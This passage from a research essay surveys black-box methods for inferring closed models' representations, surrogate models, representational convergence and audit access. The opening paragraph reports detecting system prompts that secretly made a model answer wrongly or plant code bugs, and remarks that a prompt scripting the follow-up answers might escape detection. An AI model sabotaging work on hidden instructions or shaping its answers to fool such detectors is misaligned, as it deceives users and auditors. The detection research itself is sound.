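Classifiers using the same features detected hidden instructions. Accuracy was 93% when a system prompt instructed GPT-4o-mini to answer questions wrongly, and 100% when the prompt instructed it to put bugs in code. A hidden prompt that also dictated the follow-up answers might be harder to catch. Classifiers could also tell models of different sizes apart almost perfectly, which could expose a provider that substitutes a cheaper model.

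### Useful without being a likeness

Sam and Finzi called the answer probabilities "the representation itself" in an earlier workshop version, *Eliciting Black-Box Representations from LLMs through Self-Queries*. The later paper treats them as abstract inputs to a predictor rather than explanations, which is the safer description. The vector of probabilities is an embedding built from the model's behaviour, and each coordinate corresponds to a question a researcher chose. Replacing the questions would completely change the vector without changing the model.

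The vector also can't be used to determine the model's internal geometry, since models with different geometries can give identical probabilities. Prediction requires only a reliable association between the answers and the outcome. For example, a questionnaire might predict which drivers will have accidents even if many of them lie about speeding, as long as careful and reckless drivers lie differently.

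On several tests, the vector predicted errors better than a classifier trained on the model's activations. The follow-up questions make the model do extra computation, and a classifier with about 50 inputs is easier to train than one with thousands, so these results don't show that the vector contained more information about the original answer.

Sam and colleagues tested only text questions, but the method should be easy to try on a VLM. After a model miscounts a three-legged ostrich's legs as two, a researcher could ask it whether the picture looks unusual and whether every leg is visible. With enough pictures whose leg counts are known, a classifier might learn which answers accompany a miscount. It could then flag a likely mistake without determining whether the image encoder missed the leg or the language model failed to use that information.

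If a service doesn't return probabilities, researchers would have to estimate them by asking each question many times. In a test with GPT-3.5, this lowered the score by less than two points, but asking 50 questions 20 times each would take 1,000 queries per picture.

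## How can an inference about a closed model be checked?

Suppose a closed VLM is shown a picture of a blue banana, asked what color it is, and answers "yellow" in 80 of 100 trials. The cause could be the model or any other part of the service that handles the picture, the question or the answer. Outsiders can test for many of these other causes. To find out whether their method can infer activations from answers, they have to try it on a model whose activations they can read.

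### What comes between a model and its answers

The table gives an example and a control for each main source of distortion. The calculator and the prime-number test are examples from Michaelov and colleagues.

| What intervenes | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompts | ChatGPT Images 2.0 can develop a simple prompt in its thinking mode before drawing | Repeat the prompt without thinking mode and see whether the added details remain |
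| Resized images | Anthropic shrinks large pictures, which can erase small print | Send pictures that already fit the published limits |
| Filters | A safety filter might block some answers about faces | Count refusals separately, and test similar pictures without faces |
| Tools | A calculator improves a system's arithmetic | Switch tools off, or log every call |
| Hidden reasoning | GPT-5.5 wrote more reasoning tokens as hard visual searches got larger | Compare answers with reasoning on and off, where the service allows it |
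| Routing | Google sends requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash | Include fixed questions that the two models answer differently |
| Silent updates | GPT-4's score on a prime-number test shifted between March and June 2023 | Mix the conditions in every session and repeat the fixed questions |
| Random sampling | A model picks a different odd one out when asked again | Repeat each question and report how much the answers vary |

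Mixing the conditions protects an experiment against a model update partway through. If a researcher tests yellow bananas on Monday and blue ones on Tuesday, and the provider replaces the model overnight, the change of model will look like an effect of colour. If the researcher tests both colours in random order each day, they can still compare the colours fairly within each day.

Asking the same questions at intervals can reveal that the model was replaced. If the old model gives a particular answer 90% of the time and the new one gives it 60% of the time, asking 50 times should produce that answer about 45 times before the change and 30 times after it, a difference of more than three standard errors. Sam and colleagues' follow-up questions would suit this, since the answers distinguished models of different sizes almost perfectly.

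Researchers don't always repeat their questions. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compares 45 vision models. It ran the 23 closed ones only once, at temperature 0 where the service supported it, and treats the results as deterministic. That seems optimistic, because Michaelov and colleagues report that providers don't offer fully deterministic output even when they let users adjust the sampling. One run may be enough to estimate an average over many pictures, but it can't show whether a model would give the same answer to a particular picture again.

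In triplet tasks, the order of the pictures can also bias the answer. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) averages a model's answers over all six possible orders to account for this. A model that always picked the picture on the left would pick each picture in two of the six orders, so its average would show no preference.

Other controls help show which step caused an error. In Zhang, Shi and colleagues' *GEB-BENCH* (2026), a model sees a scene and has to pick the story that shares its abstract pattern, such as recursion. It also has to name the pattern in the scene and in each story separately. GPT-5.5 named the scene's pattern in 88.1% of cases but found the matching story in only 71.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 87.6% and 66.2%. Models made some matching errors even when they had named every pattern correctly, so a failure to recognise the patterns can't explain all of the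 errors. However, the matching question contained the full text of every story, so the models had much more to read.

All these controls have limits. A researcher can switch off only the tools that a provider discloses. *LEX-EC* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a model's behaviour on altered inputs may not reveal how it reached its original answer. For example, if someone blurs the banana's outline, a model might answer "blue" only because it no longer recognises a banana.

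### Testing a method on open models

A stricter check is to apply the black-box method to an open model, using only its outputs, and measure how well the inferred representations match the model's recorded activations for the same items. Off-the-shelf word vectors provide a baseline. If they match the activations at least as well, the method has found nothing specific to that model.

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared word associations with internal activations in eight open language models, using 5,000 common nouns. In a forced-choice task, the model received a cue word with 16 other words and picked the two most closely related to the cue. Each cue had 313 trials, so that every other noun appeared with it once. In a free-association task, the model responded to each cue 126 times, writing five associated words each time. Schiekiera and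 colleagues treated two cues as similar if they drew similar responses, then compared these similarities with the similarities between the models' activations at every layer.

The forced-choice similarities correlated with the activations at 0.43 on average, compared with 0.20 for the FastText word vectors used as a baseline and 0.18 for free association. A correlation of 0.43 still accounts for only about 18% of the variation. The forced-choice map also captured local detail poorly, including on average only one of a word's five nearest neighbours in the activations. Free association probably did worse because responses could be any words, so two related cues often had few in common.

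Other models' activations were the best predictor of a model's own activations. The average similarities between words in the other seven models' activations correlated at 0.74 with those in the model under study. Together with two sets of word embeddings, these averages explained 56.9% of the variation for held-out words, and adding the model's own behaviour raised this only to 58.7%. An outsider might therefore learn more about a closed model's geometry from open models than from millions of its answers, but only if the closed model resembles the open ones. The eight models studied were all fairly small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

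Other methods have had very uneven testing.

| Method | Check on open models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a model's width from its logits | Carlini and colleagues compared the result with GPT-2 Small's known width | Passed (757 of 768 dimensions) |
| Similarity judgments | Du and colleagues and Schiekiera and colleagues compared them with activations | Partial match (correlations of 0.38 to 0.55) |
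| Inferring a compositional code from binding errors | Haputhanthri and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-VL-7B's activations | Passed for one model |
| Inferring missing information from wrong answers | Several teams trained probes on models that answered wrongly | Often failed, because the information was there |
| Searching for inputs that a classifier responds to | Carnemolla and colleagues compared UNBOX with methods that read the weights | Comparable on some measures for two image classifiers |
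| Asking models about their own states | Several teams altered activations or trained models to report preferences | Mostly failed, with some accurate reports after training |
| Sampling with chains of choices | No comparison with activations | Untested |
| Image-text loops and image edits | No comparison with activations | Untested |
| Inferring a model's architecture | No reported accuracy on models of known design | Untested |

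Zhu and colleagues ran their chains of choices only on GPT-4. Later researchers ran chains and image-text loops on open models too, but didn't compare the results with those models' activations.

It seems feasible to test the loops in an open image generator. If "cow" and "can" are linked inside the model, weakening the activation pattern for one should make the other less likely to appear. Looney's grid test would be even easier to validate, because it could be run on open VLMs whose patch grids are public.

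### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

A method that passes a check on an open model supports conclusions about a closed one only if the two models are alike in the relevant way. An open model studied in place of a closed one is called a surrogate. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how far eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families agree.

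In their main test, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each model, Chlenski and colleagues computed the log-odds of its answer,

ℓ(x) = log P(yes | x) − log P(no | x),

and then removed one sentence at a time to see how much ℓ changed. If ℓ falls from 2.0 to 0.5 without the third sentence, that sentence contributed 1.5. They used r², the share of variation in one model's results that a linear fit to the other's explains, to compare every pair of models.

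The median r² was 0.718 for the log-odds but only 0.451 for the sentences' contributions. The figures between open and closed models were 0.669 and 0.404. Agreement on contributions fell to 0.168 when the researchers removed single words instead of sentences. Two models can give the same answer while relying on different parts of the passage, so someone who explained GPT-4o's answer from Llama's behaviour could easily point to the wrong sentence.

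The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 exaggerates the contrast, because two models that are usually right will have correlated answers for that reason alone. The two figures were 0.498 and 0.428 among questions whose correct answer was "yes", and 0.407 and 0.429 among the others.

A surrogate works better for some questions than for others. In the one-third of cases where a single sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen 2.5-14B identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time. Random guessing would score 29%, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question scored 63%. In the remaining cases, Qwen identified the most influential sentence 47% of the time.

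All of these tests used text, and the closed models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) are now old. Chlenski and colleagues left out Claude and GPT-5 because they don't return log-probabilities. Their advice is to measure a surrogate's validity instead of assuming it, which applies equally to VLMs. Where a service still returns log-probabilities, a researcher could cover one region of a picture at a time and compare how much this changes the open and closed models' answers.

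### Do large models converge?

People who use surrogates sometimes cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, as a more general reason to expect similarity. It holds that as models become more capable, they converge on the same representation of reality, even if they differ in design, training data and type of input. If that were true, studying any strong open model would reveal much about closed ones.

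The evidence came from captioned pictures. For each picture, the researchers listed its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model's activations and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model's activations, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both lists. This overlap grew as the models improved.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models to see what they share. They gave each model 22,248 photos of everyday objects and recorded the activations just before its output layer. They then broke down each model's table of similarities between photos into 50 dimensions, giving every photo a value of zero or more on each. To score how universal a dimension is, they paired the dimensions of every two models one to one and measured how well each dimension matched its partners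 in the other 161 models. A score of 0 means the match was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect.

The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model agreed with each other at about 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached only 64% of the achievable maximum. People who looked at the photos with the highest values on each dimension found 78% of the least universal dimensions uninterpretable, but only 4% of the most universal ones. The widely shared dimensions mostly grouped objects by kind, such as animals or food.

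Neither a model's size nor its accuracy predicted how universal its dimensions were, which fits poorly with the idea that better models converge. Architecture made no significant difference either. But models with more universal dimensions better predicted both human similarity judgments (a correlation of 0.76) and activity in the visual cortex of macaques (0.74).

Dimensions peculiar to one model contributed as much to its similarity structure as shared dimensions did, which may be the most important result for using open models as surrogates. Mahner and colleagues call the convergence "far from complete". An open model might therefore be a reasonable guide to whether a closed VLM separates animals from tools, but a poor guide to how it encodes texture. Even the first inference is an extrapolation, because none of the 162 models was a closed VLM.

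The strongest criticism of the Platonic hypothesis is that common similarity scores rise with a model's size even when two representations are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed this and traced it to width and depth. When representations with d coordinates are compared on n pictures, the score expected by chance grows roughly as d/n for measures that use all the distances or correlations at once. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. The number of chances for a lucky match rises from 144 for two 12-layer models to 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

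Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the pairs, so that each picture went with a random caption, and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. If only 5% of shuffled scores exceed a threshold τ, the calibrated score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from the global measures. It remained for nearest-neighbour overlap, where the overlap expected by chance is only k/(n − 1), or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 pictures. Distances between neighbours didn't converge. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models come to agree on which items are close together but not on how close they are.

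The correction may be too strong. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), the best match among shuffled pairs grows with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses, so the threshold can subtract more from larger models and erase a real trend. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of taking the best match, the trend with language-model size kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

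*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models also share a larger structure, the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest network of links that connects all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree result mostly repeats the neighbour evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise finds the relationship between performance and similarity only in the nearest-neighbour measure.

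### Agreement and shared data

Models can agree without having discovered anything fundamental about reality. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that embeddings of text, pictures, sound and brain activity share much structure. They cite an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues that matched photos to categories by comparing a vision model's internal similarities with a language model's, without any labelled pairs. The matches were correct 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

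But Ramidi and Scharp reject the Platonic interpretation. The shared structure might come from the algorithms that produce embeddings, from how human brains organise information, or from the environments people live in. People choose what to photograph and how to describe it, so a model trained on captions and a model trained on photos both learn from human choices.

Mahner and colleagues' results give some support to this view. A model trained only on faces had a universality score of 0.056, while similar models trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. But models trained on a large photo collection scored about the same as models trained on a much larger version of it, so the content of the data may matter more than the amount.

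*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) goes further and suggests that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation. That could be true of uncorrected global scores. Chance can't explain the neighbour overlap that remained after calibration, but shared data could.

The reason for the agreement may not matter to someone who only wants a surrogate. If an open and a closed model both associate cows with grass because both learned from the same websites, studying the open model still helps predict the closed one. These predictions can fail when the models' training data differ, for instance because a company has licensed private medical images.

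Shared training data matters more when researchers treat agreement between models as confirmation. The correlations of about 0.5 between image-text loops from different companies might reflect training on the same web pictures, in which case the models do not provide independent evidence. One model may even have learned from the other's output, as BLIP3-o did from GPT-4o's images. Invented shapes and objects would make a better test, since no model could have learned what usually appears with them.

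### How much access does a sound conclusion need?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that outsiders can't rigorously audit an AI system through its inputs and outputs alone. Apollo Research, which took part in the work, summarises their reasons in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Observing a system's behaviour seldom gives a general understanding of it, black-box tests can be unreliable, and finding a failure from outside gives little guidance on how to fix it. White-box tests can find weaknesses more efficiently and can show whether a model does the right thing for the right reason.

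AI companies worry that auditors with this access could steal the weights. Apollo Research acknowledges the danger and suggests having auditors work in a secure room or use software that lets them run tests on a model's internals without copying them.

Behavioural tests can sometimes also check why a model gives the answers it does. Asadi and colleagues showed, without internal access, that leading models could answer most benchmark questions about images without the images. But such a test works only for explanations that someone thinks to test, and an auditor who never removed the images would have seen good scores and confident descriptions.

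For scientific research, Michaelov and colleagues advise using a model with published weights whenever possible. Cost is less of an obstacle than it was, since the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States gives researchers free access to the activations of widely used open models. Michaelov and colleagues would let reviewers reject papers that draw conclusions from closed models without addressing the problems this creates. They also caution that open weights may not be enough, because explaining a model's behavior can require its training data.

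They do accept closed models for some purposes. One is an existence proof, in which a single success shows that a system can do a task. Claude Opus 4.8's near-perfect visual search is an example, and it holds even if nobody knows how the model did it. Another is research on how deployed systems affect people. If a company's VLM misjudges job candidates' photos, testing an open substitute is a poor replacement for testing the product itself.

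White-box evidence isn't necessarily better than evidence from outputs. Chlenski and colleagues found that attention patterns, which record how strongly each part of a text draws on the others, were very similar across open models (a median r² of 0.904). But these patterns barely predicted which sentences affected the answers (0.002). An outsider can measure that effect by deleting sentences. The result counts against attention as an explanation more than against white-box methods in general, since researchers with the weights can also change activations directly and observe the effect.

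The access a researcher needs depends on the claim. Repeated trials are enough to show that a service usually answers "yellow" to pictures of blue bananas, but a researcher has to read the activations to find out whether its image encoder encoded the blue.

*When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026) shows how a researcher can revise a claim to fit the evidence. In its text-only experiments, five copies of a model discussed a false claim, such as that lemons cure cancer, and then received a correction. In one condition, a program told every copy to find a flaw in the consensus whenever their answers became too similar. The program judged similarity by the distances between the answers in an external embedding model, so those distances describe the text the copies wrote, not their activations.

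With GPT-4o-mini, the instruction to disagree raised the share of groups that abandoned the false claim from 43.9% to 61.6%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share barely changed, from 27.1% to 26.1%, although its answers also became more varied. In a sample of Gemini's responses after the instruction, 94% offered a new argument for the same false conclusion.

The written answers don't establish that Gemini represents the false belief more deeply. Arman states that an earlier version of the paper used such representational language "prematurely", and the current version uses geometric terms only for the embeddings of the written answers. It also limits the comparison to two specific models rather than the GPT and Gemini families, and doesn't claim that more varied answers caused the improvement in GPT-4o-mini. To justify the representational language, Arman proposes repeating the experiment on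 open models and adjusting their activations along a direction related to truth. If that led stubborn groups to give up the false claim when the written instruction didn't, it would be evidence of a cause inside the model.
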